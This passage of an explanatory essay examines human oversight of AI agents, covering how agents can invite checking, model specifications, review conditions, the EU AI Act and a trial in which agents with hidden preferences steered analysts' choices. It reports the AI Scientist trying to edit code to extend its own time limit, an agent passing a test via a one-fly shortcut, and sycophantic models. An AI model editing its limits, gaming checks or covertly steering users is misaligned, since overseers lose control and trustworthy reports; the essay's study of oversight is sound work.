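That last part goes beyond helping people check the agent, because the provocateur also tests their own thinking, including the request. If an accounts manager tells the agent to treat small price differences as rounding, a provocateur might point out that one supplier's differences always favour the supplier. The manager may have a good reason for the rule, but now has to give it. Such a challenge could improve a decision even when the agent has followed its instructions perfectly. It would add little to a routine task such as matching one invoice with one purchase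 order.

Designers had asked for some of this before agents became common. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) sets out 18 guidelines for products that use AI. Horvitz, whose work on LookOut supports restraint, co-wrote it. Under the guidelines, a system should make clear how well it can do its job and why it did what it did, make its mistakes easy to correct, and ask or do less when it is unsure of the user's goal. The guidelines cover any AI product, so they offer little guidance on a system that takes fifty steps before anyone looks at it.

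### How the techniques work

Each technique for inviting checks deals with a different failure, and each needs some machinery behind the words.

An agent can match its wording to its accuracy only if there is a record of how often it has been right. Someone must sort its past output by type, compare it with verified answers and assign a phrase to each level of accuracy. Suppose the agent was right about 3,992 of 4,000 exact matches but only 270 of 300 matches that relied on rounding. It can report the exact matches as "matched" and the others as "probably matched, but about one in ten of these is wrong". This discourages the clerk from trusting both kinds equally. The record also has to be long enough to give a reliable estimate. If the agent was right 270 times out of 300, its true rate probably lies between 86% and 93%, but if it was right 18 times out of 20, the rate could easily be anywhere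 from 70% to 97%.

A confidence label can be accurate without helping anyone find errors. In the earlier example, the agent that invited checking vouched for 208 invoices, of which 205 were sound and three were duplicates. It could label every one "98.6% likely to be correct" and be right on average, but the labels would not show the clerk which invoices were duplicates. Like any blanket hedge, they would leave d′ unchanged.

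An agent can ask a clarifying question to avoid misunderstanding its instructions. One way to decide whether to ask is to do the job under each plausible reading and compare the results. If a tolerance of 1% and a tolerance of £5 produce the same matches, the agent doesn't need to ask. If the matches differ for nine invoices, one question settles all nine. But this method can't catch the duplicates if the agent sees nothing ambiguous about them.

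A list of assumptions shows people the choices that the agent made without asking. For each assumption, the agent should record what it assumed, how many items this affected and how to reverse it. The list can reveal errors that the agent has not noticed. If it includes "treated invoices with different numbers as different purchases", a clerk who knows that one supplier reissues unpaid bills under new numbers would see at once how the agent could miss duplicates. Each entry has to be specific, because "assumed the records are accurate" would give the clerk nothing to act on.

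Offering several options counters people's tendency to accept a single recommendation. If an invoice is £600 above the purchase order, the agent could offer to pay it in full, pay the undisputed part or hold the payment, and state what each would cost. Each option must be one that a sensible person might choose, or the agent is in effect still making a single recommendation. Hypothesis-driven support goes further by presenting the evidence for and against each option without recommending any.

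Counter-arguments are meant to help a reviewer who notices a discrepancy but decides that the agent probably knows better. A developer can give a second model the same documents and instruct it to make the best case against paying. For one of the duplicates, it might report that the supplier, amount and delivery date match those on a bill the company paid in March, which an agent that looks only for a matching purchase order could easily miss. The risk is that a model told to object will always find something, so the clerk may have to read 200 weak objections to find three good ones.

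Agents help reviewers who can't open every document by pointing to the riskiest parts. To rank the invoices, the agent can multiply the chance of an error by its cost. A £40,000 invoice with a 1% chance of being entirely wrong has an expected loss of £400, while a £200 invoice with a 20% chance has an expected loss of £40, so the clerk should open the larger one first. A poor ranking steers the clerk away from the real errors, and a few random checks only partly make up for this. If the clerk opened 20 of the 208 invoices at random, the sample would have only about a 26% chance of including at least one of the three duplicates.

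### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these include several of the same behaviours. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises it around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of honesty and transparency includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

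Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec already asked the model to state doubts and ask questions, but not firmly. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, reports that the February 2025 version made expressing uncertainty, stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions "guidelines", the weakest kind of instruction. The version of 27 October 2025 gave a reason for them when it listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). It also told the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask questions as appropriate.

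The 2026 version adds examples. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example that closely resembles the clerk's problem. A user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but it must still stop in a case involving the supplier's bank details. This saves the user from routine questions without letting the model act alone on the kind of change a fraudster might make.

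Under the Spec, the model should voice disagreement and then leave the decision to the person. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on users who might regret an angry email. The model can raise the point and help the user reflect, but a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". This is milder than Sarkar's provocateur, because the model objects when the user seems likely to regret something and has no general duty to challenge people.

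Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be open about how confident it is, to say when a plan seems mistaken while respecting the person's final decision, and to support people's independent thinking. Because waiting for an answer during long tasks can take a lot of time, Anthropic suggests that Claude keep working after posing a question, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It considers a pause most worthwhile just before a destructive action. Both companies therefore want models to admit doubt and leave people in charge without asking a question at every step.

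These documents state intentions, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. The Spec also lets developers instruct the model within its limits. A company can therefore tell an agent to proceed on its best assumption, as OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide recommended, and many users will never see the questions the model would otherwise have asked.

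### Cost, annoyance and the appeal of agreement

The most practical objection is that checking can take more time than the errors it catches are worth. Mitchell and colleagues largely accept the premise. They treat expert attention as scarce, and their batch reviews and standing permissions are meant to reduce interruptions. They disagree with defenders of directive agents about what to count. A calculation in minutes per question leaves out any effect on the reviewer's skill or on the next round of training. Those effects could be large, but they can't be included until someone measures them.

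People may also tire of an agent that challenges them. The designer Maggie Appleton gave Claude a critical persona and asked it what the men of the Enlightenment believed. It objected that the question was too broad and that the Enlightenment had no single school of thought, then suggested narrower questions. She liked the answer but conceded that it wouldn't help someone who wanted a quick summary, as most users usually do. UX Magazine likewise warns that too much pushback frustrates people, though it considers some resistance vital in educational tools and decision aids. It makes sense to vary the amount of challenge with the task. For example, an agent could question a new payment policy at length but match invoices without comment.

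A harder objection is that many people prefer fluent agreement, so a company that sells a more argumentative agent may lose customers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, but reply that satisfaction is a poor measure of oversight. They cite research in which sycophantic models, which flatter users or agree with them too readily, endorsed users' actions more often than other people would. Users still preferred and trusted these models more. User approval is therefore useful for training only if developers check it against a separate measure, such as how many planted errors users caught.

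OpenAI's recent changes show how awkward it is for a company to follow users' preferences without flattering them. Its 2026 Spec drops most of the detailed guidance on style because style should follow each user's preferences. But according to Infobae, it also bars models from adopting a slant merely because the person seems to want to hear it. On the day OpenAI published the Spec, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to use less flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The update applied to the free and cheaper Go plans, but not to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans.

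Some critics think the problem will solve itself because people may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Others expect better explanations and logs to be enough. Mitchell and colleagues want those too, but note that people rarely study every detail, and that an explanation can be wrong or draw people towards the agent's answer.

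That reply also applies to the style they favour. A list of doubts is one more thing for a tired clerk to skim, and the agent that made the mistakes usually writes it. Some of the proposed safeguards don't rely on the agent to report its own mistakes. Ordinary software can search for repeated amounts, and an auditor can compare the agent's summary with the raw log of what it did.

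## The case for changing the conditions of review rather than the agent's manner

Some researchers think that an agent's manner matters less than the conditions in which people review its work. An auditor, for example, can compare an agent's summary with its log only if someone has kept the log, hired the auditor and allowed time to read it. Changing the agent's wording cannot give a reviewer time, knowledge, the authority to stop something or a reason to look. On this view, oversight is a job that someone has to design, with its own hours, training and powers.

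Suppose the clerk has two hours for the 208 invoices that the agent passed, and that checking one properly takes two minutes. The clerk can open 60 of them, or about 29%. Suppose too that the clerk recognises 80% of the errors in the invoices they open, and that managers back them in 90% of the cases where they want to hold a payment. If the clerk picks invoices at random, the expected share of errors stopped is:

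0.29 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 21%

If clearer wording helped the clerk recognise every error in an opened invoice, the share would rise only from 21% to 26%. Giving the clerk two more hours instead would double it from 21% to 42%. These figures are hypothetical, but the result is the product of three shares, so a low value for any one limits it, however high the others are.

### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

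Passi and Singh (2026) apply this view to AI agents in *The Oversight Fallacy*. They argue that the usual remedy, a "human in the loop", places a person near the system without giving them the means to supervise it. Passi also co-wrote the papers led by Mitchell and Dhanorkar, so the three papers are not independent.

The two researchers observed a computational biology laboratory where a team tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. The team writes a task, runs agents on it under fixed conditions, then examines the output, traces and logs. A laboratory is useful for studying oversight because scientists care about how an agent reached a result as well as whether the result is right.

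Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what it does. They cite the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI that runs its own experiments. Its developers had limited how long each experiment could take. When some ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Passi and Singh list four components of effective oversight. Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means seeing its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output. Control means being able to limit its tools, data and actions. Intervention means pausing, correcting or undoing its work in time. Intervention depends on the other three. For example, a clerk who can't tell when an agent is going wrong won't know when to pause it. But in the systems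 they observed, developers had put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering

People can oversee an agent after, during or before its run, and the laboratory had trouble with all three.

Post-hoc auditing means reviewing the output and records after the agent has finished. One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a light that turned on and off. The agent had to average each fly's speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its figures fell within the allowed tolerance, so it appeared to have passed. When the team reviewed its steps, they found that it had used the speeds of only one fly, which happened to be close to the group's average.

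The figures were acceptable this time, but the same shortcut could easily give a wrong answer on the next set of flies. Only a person who read the record would know to expect that, so judging oversight only by the finished work would miss the problem.

Reading the record is the difficult part, because it can be long even for a simple task. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

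Monitoring an agent in real time lets a person stop a small mistake before it grows, but the person has the same volume of information to read and less time to read it. Passi and Singh therefore want agents to display a few cues that an expert can act on. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, showed them one for a task that classified a fly's leg as planted or swinging. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, something has already gone wrong.

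The same task included an error that this plot would not reveal. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the legs still alternate, but each label describes the wrong moment. A good cue reveals the failures that someone thought of when choosing it, but it may not reveal others. Ryo was also explaining how he would check an analysis, not supervising an agent live, so the example doesn't show how well people use such cues at an agent's pace.

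Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The team debated how much of the method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. Rachel, who supervised the project, also worried that a maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test.

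An accounts clerk who uses an agent to match invoices faces a more ordinary version of this problem. Writing down every rule about rounding, reissued invoices and part deliveries might take longer than matching the invoices by hand. If the clerk writes down only a few rules, the agent decides how to handle the other cases.

### What developers and employers should change

Passi and Singh divide responsibility for fixing this between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. They say builders should let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, and should provide detailed controls and explain each one. Builders should also choose what to show according to the task and the person, so that an expert doing high-stakes work gets detailed traces while a novice gets alerts and short summaries.

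Deployers should secure the right to see logs and commission independent reviews before they adopt an agent, because afterwards they depend on the vendor's goodwill. They should define in advance what counts as an incident, and include cases like the fruit flies, where an acceptable answer came from an unacceptable method. They should name the people who can halt an agent, revoke its passwords or demand a rerun, and count this work as part of their jobs. Teams and the organisation as a whole should also have their own reviews, so that oversight doesn't depend on a single user.

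Some companies already change the conditions of review after failures. Passi and Singh cite press reports that Amazon, after coding mishaps and major outages in its shopping business, introduced extra documentation, approvals and dual review for risky software changes. Its executives called this "controlled friction". Dual review alone may not be enough, though, since adding a second crew member did not affect the students' errors in Skitka's study.

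Passi and Singh did not test these measures, though the laboratory cases explain why they might work. Experiments on accountability and on the order of judgement come closer to testing review conditions. Cost also matters. In the invoice example, two more hours would stop an average of about 0.6 more of the three duplicates in each batch. The extra time is easily worthwhile if the duplicates average £5,000, but probably not if they average £50.

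### Checking 82 grades in 20 minutes

Even reviewers who know the subject can struggle with a badly designed review task. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with twelve people who had experience grading in psychology or computer science. An AI model had marked two exercises with 41 answers each. Participants had 20 minutes to check the marks against a sample solution, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers say the task had no direct time pressure, perhaps because they asked participants to try out approaches rather than to finish.

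Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but soon found this unachievable. They reported feeling frustrated, bored, useless or unsupported, and one said that "you still had to read everything". On reflection, they preferred to check a subset, such as answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, or students whom the AI had narrowly failed.

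Which answers reviewers chose to check affected how the work felt. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students who might fail because of an AI error, and had a better time. These two reviewers would also catch different errors, because someone who looks only for harsh marks will miss the generous ones. If an employer lets reviewers choose what to check, they may pick the checks that feel most worthwhile even when others matter more.

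Participants wanted a clear role, insight into the AI's abilities and reasoning, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people. They then designed paper interfaces to match. All four groups sorted or grouped the answers so that reviewers could focus on the important ones. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers, because the buttons tempted people to regrade everything. Others added a penguin that danced at good answers, a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd ones with colleagues, and reminders to take a break or stop.

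Some of these wishes conflict with oversight. Faas and colleagues warn that a humanlike AI colleague may make reviewers more biased. Removing the accept button reduces the workload but also removes a record of which answers anyone looked at. The researchers did not report how many of the AI's errors participants found, so the workshops show what a small group of reviewers wanted after a brief trial, but not what would make them better at reviewing.

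### Who takes the blame

One workshop group felt that a person should be responsible for each grade, since nobody could blame the AI. That may be reasonable if the person has real control. Otherwise, they can end up in the position that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes, where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

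Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the relevant tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had put up with faulty filters for weeks and the designers had left out the reading the operators needed.

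Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that "human error" usually refers to the operator and rarely to the designer or manager. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft even when software controls it for most of the flight.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The machine's operators could not have seen the fault, and investigators had months to trace it before the press took an interest. Elish studied a few famous accidents and the public reaction to them, so her article doesn't establish how often operators take undeserved blame or how courts would treat them.

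Workplace agents create a similar risk because an approval prompt records who clicked "yes". If a duplicate payment goes out, the log shows which clerk approved it. An agent that invites checking could make the clerk's position worse, because a vendor whose agent listed 40 things to verify can say it warned the clerk, even if the employer allowed time to verify only five.

### How oversight rules can protect bad systems

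In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight as intended. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, because agencies and vendors can point to the human reviewer when someone objects.

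One of his examples is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced with the help of a secret commercial formula that estimated his risk of reoffending. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores if they received written warnings about the scores' limits and kept their own discretion. The court accepted the formula partly because of that discretion, though nobody had shown that judges could tell when a score was wrong.

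Lack of time makes the problem worse. A University of Michigan news item, Hindi's *Green* (2025), quotes him as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the agency's case. A company could gather similar evidence by planting known errors in a trial run, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and adopt the agent only if its clerks catch enough of them.

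His evidence comes mainly from tools that score people, for example in courts, where a reviewer may never learn the right answer. Checking an agent's code or invoices is often easier. The second flaw he identifies follows from the first, so his argument for it is weaker where a trial shows that reviewers catch most errors.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Green published his argument before the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI that grades students, screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Article 14 would not normally cover an agent that matches invoices.

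Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
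- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure

When certain systems identify someone from a distance by their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

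These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as grading and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act covers much of what Passi and Singh ask for, including knowledge, control and authority. But it sets no minimum time per case, maximum caseload or share of errors that an overseer must catch, and it prescribes no test of whether oversight is effective. A university could give a trained lecturer full authority over an AI's grades but only 20 minutes to review 82 answers. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as "necessary support".

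The duty on automation bias is also modest. Explaining the bias to Skitka's students did not reduce their errors of omission, so a deployer could make overseers fully aware of it without reducing those errors.

### What reviewers inherit from the agent

Defenders of a style that invites checking can reply that an organisation has to work with whatever the agent shows. Even with all day to check, the clerk would still have to work out an undisclosed rounding rule from the invoices. The operators at Three Mile Island had authority over the pumps but lacked the reading they needed. The laboratory team found the fruit-fly shortcut because they had a record of the agent's steps.

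Both research groups that studied review conditions give this reply some support. Half of Passi and Singh's recommendations are for builders and concern what the agent displays and what it lets users control. Participants in three of the four grading workshops asked for confidence scores, and one participant wanted to start where the AI was least sure, "where they need me most".

The invoice arithmetic also supports this. Suppose the agent's report directs the clerk to 60 invoices that include two of the three duplicates. The share of errors the clerk opens rises from 29% to 67%, and the share stopped becomes 0.67 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 48%. That is slightly better than two more hours of random checks. But the agent must be able to flag as risky the invoices it has wrongly passed, and the clerk must still have the original two hours to open them.

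Employers can add their own software checks to make up for some of what an agent leaves out, or refuse to buy a product that doesn't keep proper logs. A large bank may be able to negotiate for better records, but a firm with one accounts clerk mostly has to accept the default settings, so the developer's choices largely determine what anyone there can check.

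## Does an agent's recommendation change what people decide?

Defenders of directive agents worry that people reject good advice, while critics worry that people accept whatever an agent proposes. Both concerns depend on how much a recommendation changes people's decisions. In October 2026, Anthropic published a trial that measured this effect with professional analysts and a working agent.

### Four choices and a coin flip

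In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to do an analysis with Claude Code. Causal inference is the part of statistics that tries to establish whether one thing causes another. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the work took about an hour, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

The analysts evaluated an advice service that Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative, subsidised for its members. Farms could choose whether to join, and the cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the board was looking for a productivity gain of about 3–4%. Each analyst submitted an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

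To reach the estimate, the analysts had to make four choices, each between two options a competent statistician could defend. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes several of these options, and OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

| Choice | What the analysts had to decide | Agreed with the agent |
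|---|---|---|
| Productivity measure | Yield per hectare, or yield per dollar of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | How to weight the data | 90% |
| Comparison method | Compare the level of productivity on different farms, or how much it changed | 82% |
| Coverage | All member farms, or only those in the service | 81% |

These choices can easily change the answer. If a farm spends 10% more and harvests 5% more from the same land, its yield per hectare rises by 5%, but its yield per dollar falls by about 4.5%.

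For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers wrote this preference into a hidden system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user types anything. The agent had to argue for its option honestly, without distorting the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flip.

Because of the coin flip, analysts who ignored the agent would agree with it about half the time, whatever their own views. The analysts agreed with it 86% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues also express this as a gap of 72 percentage points, meaning that switching the agent's preference from one option to the other made analysts, on average, 72 points more likely to choose the option it now preferred. The result would look the same if analysts had followed the agent in 72% of the choices and ignored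 it in the rest.

Some analysts had already taken a side before the agent made its case. According to the news agency Mediafax, they switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Few of them, then, would have switched without the agent's disagreement. But they kept their position in about 40% of the cases where the agent disagreed, whereas analysts in the trial as a whole went against the agent only 14% of the time. Having a view beforehand may therefore offer some protection against the agent's influence, although people who form a view early may just be harder to persuade.

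IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups. Still, the result contrasts with Logg's forecasting experiment, in which national security professionals gave little weight to anyone's advice. Those professionals received a forecast from a source they had not worked with, while the analysts spent an hour with an agent that gave them reasons and could carry out whichever option they picked.

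### Whose reasons the analysts gave

The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, so inattention does not explain the result. In the closing questionnaire, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. According to OBOZ.UA, the agent had influenced the analysts who rated the recommendation as more their own about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more of the credit.

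Someone who repeats an agent's argument has not necessarily stopped thinking. People are likely to repeat reasons they find convincing, and they often explain a decision without listing everyone who helped them reach it. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid points out that following a sound argument is not the same as giving up one's independence. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

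Either way, the borrowed arguments make it harder to supervise the analyst. A manager often tests a decision by asking for the reasons behind it. In this trial, the manager would often have heard the analyst repeat the agent's reasons and could have mistaken them for a second, independent opinion.

### The final recommendation

A fifth coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent would favour. When the agent favoured extending the service to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative.

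This difference may be due to chance. Researchers assess this with a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the agent's preference made no difference. By convention, they want it to be below 0.05. In the main analysis, which adjusts for some of the analysts' characteristics, the effect was 17 points and the p-value was 0.069. TecnoAndroid reports that the p-value was 0.037 without the adjustment. Both p-values cover the full range of recommendations, including prolonging the service, and both come from one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the direction the researchers predicted. Counting effects in both directions would roughly double the p-values to about 0.14 and 0.07, both above 0.05.

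But 50 people are too few to rule out a large effect. With that p-value, the 17-point estimate is compatible with anything from a slight effect in the opposite direction to one of about 40 points. The researchers also tested whether the agent could lead analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, such as extending a service that had missed the board's threshold. They estimated that the agent's preference raised the rate by 23 points, but this result is also inconclusive (p = 0.110).

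The researchers think the effect was weaker because by this stage the analysts had a number and a threshold to compare it with. However, the number depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Herdagdelen and colleagues had not registered this analysis in advance, so other researchers need to repeat it, but it fits the rest of the evidence. An agent can determine a decision by influencing the choice of measure and method, without persuading anyone about the decision itself. A manager who checks only whether the recommendation follows from the estimate will miss this influence.

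The same pattern appears in daily work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI agent in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks. The agent drafted a report on each alert, sometimes with recommended actions. Analysts sometimes cut the recommendation but still filed the agent's account of the evidence almost unchanged. They kept a median of 94.2% of the draft, compared with 97.2% for analysts who left the recommendation in. Keeping the account may have been sensible, because a good investigation can end in a poor recommendation. But cutting the recommendation would not have corrected anything the investigation had missed.

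### Limits of the trial

Every agent in the trial favored one side, which is the most important limit for judging interaction style. No group worked with an agent that presented both sides evenly or asked the analysts what they thought. The trial compared directive agents that favored opposite sides, and it shows that which side an agent favors matters. It can't show how much less influence an agent would have if it invited people to challenge it.

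Both options were reasonable, so an analyst who followed the agent made no mistake. The 86% agreement rate could be much lower if the agent proposed something plainly wrong. The agent was also instructed not to defend an option against clear evidence.

The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to make the effect measurable, so an ordinary agent may push less hard. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) indicates that ordinary agents do have leanings. Its experiments gave agents identical medical data but labelled the supposed cause of a disease as a vaccine, alcohol or an unnamed "exposure X". The label affected which variables the agents included in their analysis. With one model, GLM-5.2, the vaccine results moved closer to the others as the prompt gave clearer guidance about the right method. Users who know which analysis they want can therefore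 reduce an agent's leaning by asking for that analysis. The Greenfields analysts had no such instructions, and choosing the method was their job.

If many agents share a preference, their recommendations could do more harm than random ones, because they push people in the same direction. Suppose five research teams are choosing between two equally popular methods. If they decide independently, all five will choose the same one about 6% of the time. If they all use an agent with the same preference and each follows it 86% of the time, they will all agree about 47% of the time. A reader who sees five studies using the same method might take this as confirmation that the method was right.

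The trial covered one task, one profession and one model, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 analysts had started. Anthropic also sells the agent, which gives it little reason to exaggerate a finding like this but is a reason for caution about another comparison in the data, which makes the agent look good.

Another 11 analysts did the task without an AI agent. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65. However, the 11 had chosen to work without AI, and Mediafax notes that they had less experience on average, so their errors may reflect these differences as much as the lack of an agent. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the agent prevented more harm than its preferences caused. A randomised comparison could still find a benefit, since an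 agent could prevent coding errors even if it also decided questions that the analyst was supposed to decide.

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should argue both sides, or ask for the user's view before giving their own, but did not test either idea. The second may not work, because 60% of analysts who already had a view abandoned it once the agent argued against them.

### Evidence without a recommendation

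An agent can also lay out the evidence without making a recommendation, an approach called hypothesis-driven support that Tim Miller of the University of Queensland proposed in 2023. As Benk and Miller explain it, a person who receives a recommendation has to judge both which option is right and whether the advice is good, at the same time. The second judgment can replace the first. A clerk whose agent recommends paying an invoice may judge the agent's reliability instead of reading the invoice.

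Benk and Miller describe two fictional forensic analysts who search thousands of files for a suspect. Laura's system names a match, highlights the evidence and reports high confidence, and she agrees with it. Sergio's system lets him explore ambiguities and other readings of the data without giving a verdict. Both analysts identify the same suspect, so the two systems would score equally on accuracy in this case. But if Laura has come to accept matches on weaker evidence, she will make different mistakes from Sergio across the thousands of files.

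Their experiment tested this with 290 people in the UK. Participants did ten of the word puzzles with feedback and ten without, and each puzzle contained misleading cues. GPT-4 produced the AI's answers in advance, and 70% were correct. One group had no AI, and the other four each received a different kind of AI help. The relevant measure was the criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before giving a verdict.

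| Help from the AI | Criterion, compared with no AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 | below 0.001 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 | below 0.001 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 | 0.137 |

Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity, the ability to tell a real theme from a false one, differed significantly between the groups. The criterion, meaning how much evidence people needed before accepting a theme, fell in all three groups that received a recommendation. The group that received evidence alone did not differ significantly from the group with no AI.

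A hypothetical person with a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 1.16, the baseline in Benk and Miller's statistical model, would find about 25% of real themes and wrongly accept about 5% of false ones. If the criterion fell by 0.34, these figures would rise to about 37% and 9%. In Laura's case, this would mean about 450 more false matches for every 10,000 innocent files, but also more correct matches among the guilty ones.

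The largest shift came in the group whose recommendations included explanations and signs of uncertainty, features that many designers would add to encourage checking. The groups that received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion further between the practice and test puzzles. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not affect their criterion.

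People who received only evidence avoided the shift but took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation. At that rate, 212 decisions would take an extra hour and nine minutes. Accuracy was no better, so a manager could reasonably question whether the extra time was worthwhile. Benk and Miller would answer that showing only evidence keeps people's standard of evidence steady, which matters most when a false accusation is much worse than a missed suspect. Sensitivity also improved most from practice to test in the evidence-only group, so the extra effort may help people learn.

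The results support hypothesis-driven design less strongly than the table suggests. The group that saw only evidence had a criterion just 0.10 higher than the group that saw only a recommendation. With a standard error of roughly 0.06, that difference could easily be due to chance. The difference between the evidence-only group and the group that saw recommendations with explanations is much clearer, at 0.25.

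The shift may also not have been a bias. The baseline was very cautious, and all the groups stayed on the cautious side of zero. If the AI announced themes more often than such cautious people did, agreeing with it some of the time would lower their criterion. A lower criterion could be harmful for someone accusing suspects and useful for someone screening for fraud. An accounts clerk is usually looking for faulty invoices, so a recommendation to pay might instead raise the clerk's criterion, meaning they would need more evidence before objecting, but a word puzzle can't show whether this happens.

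### When the advice is wrong

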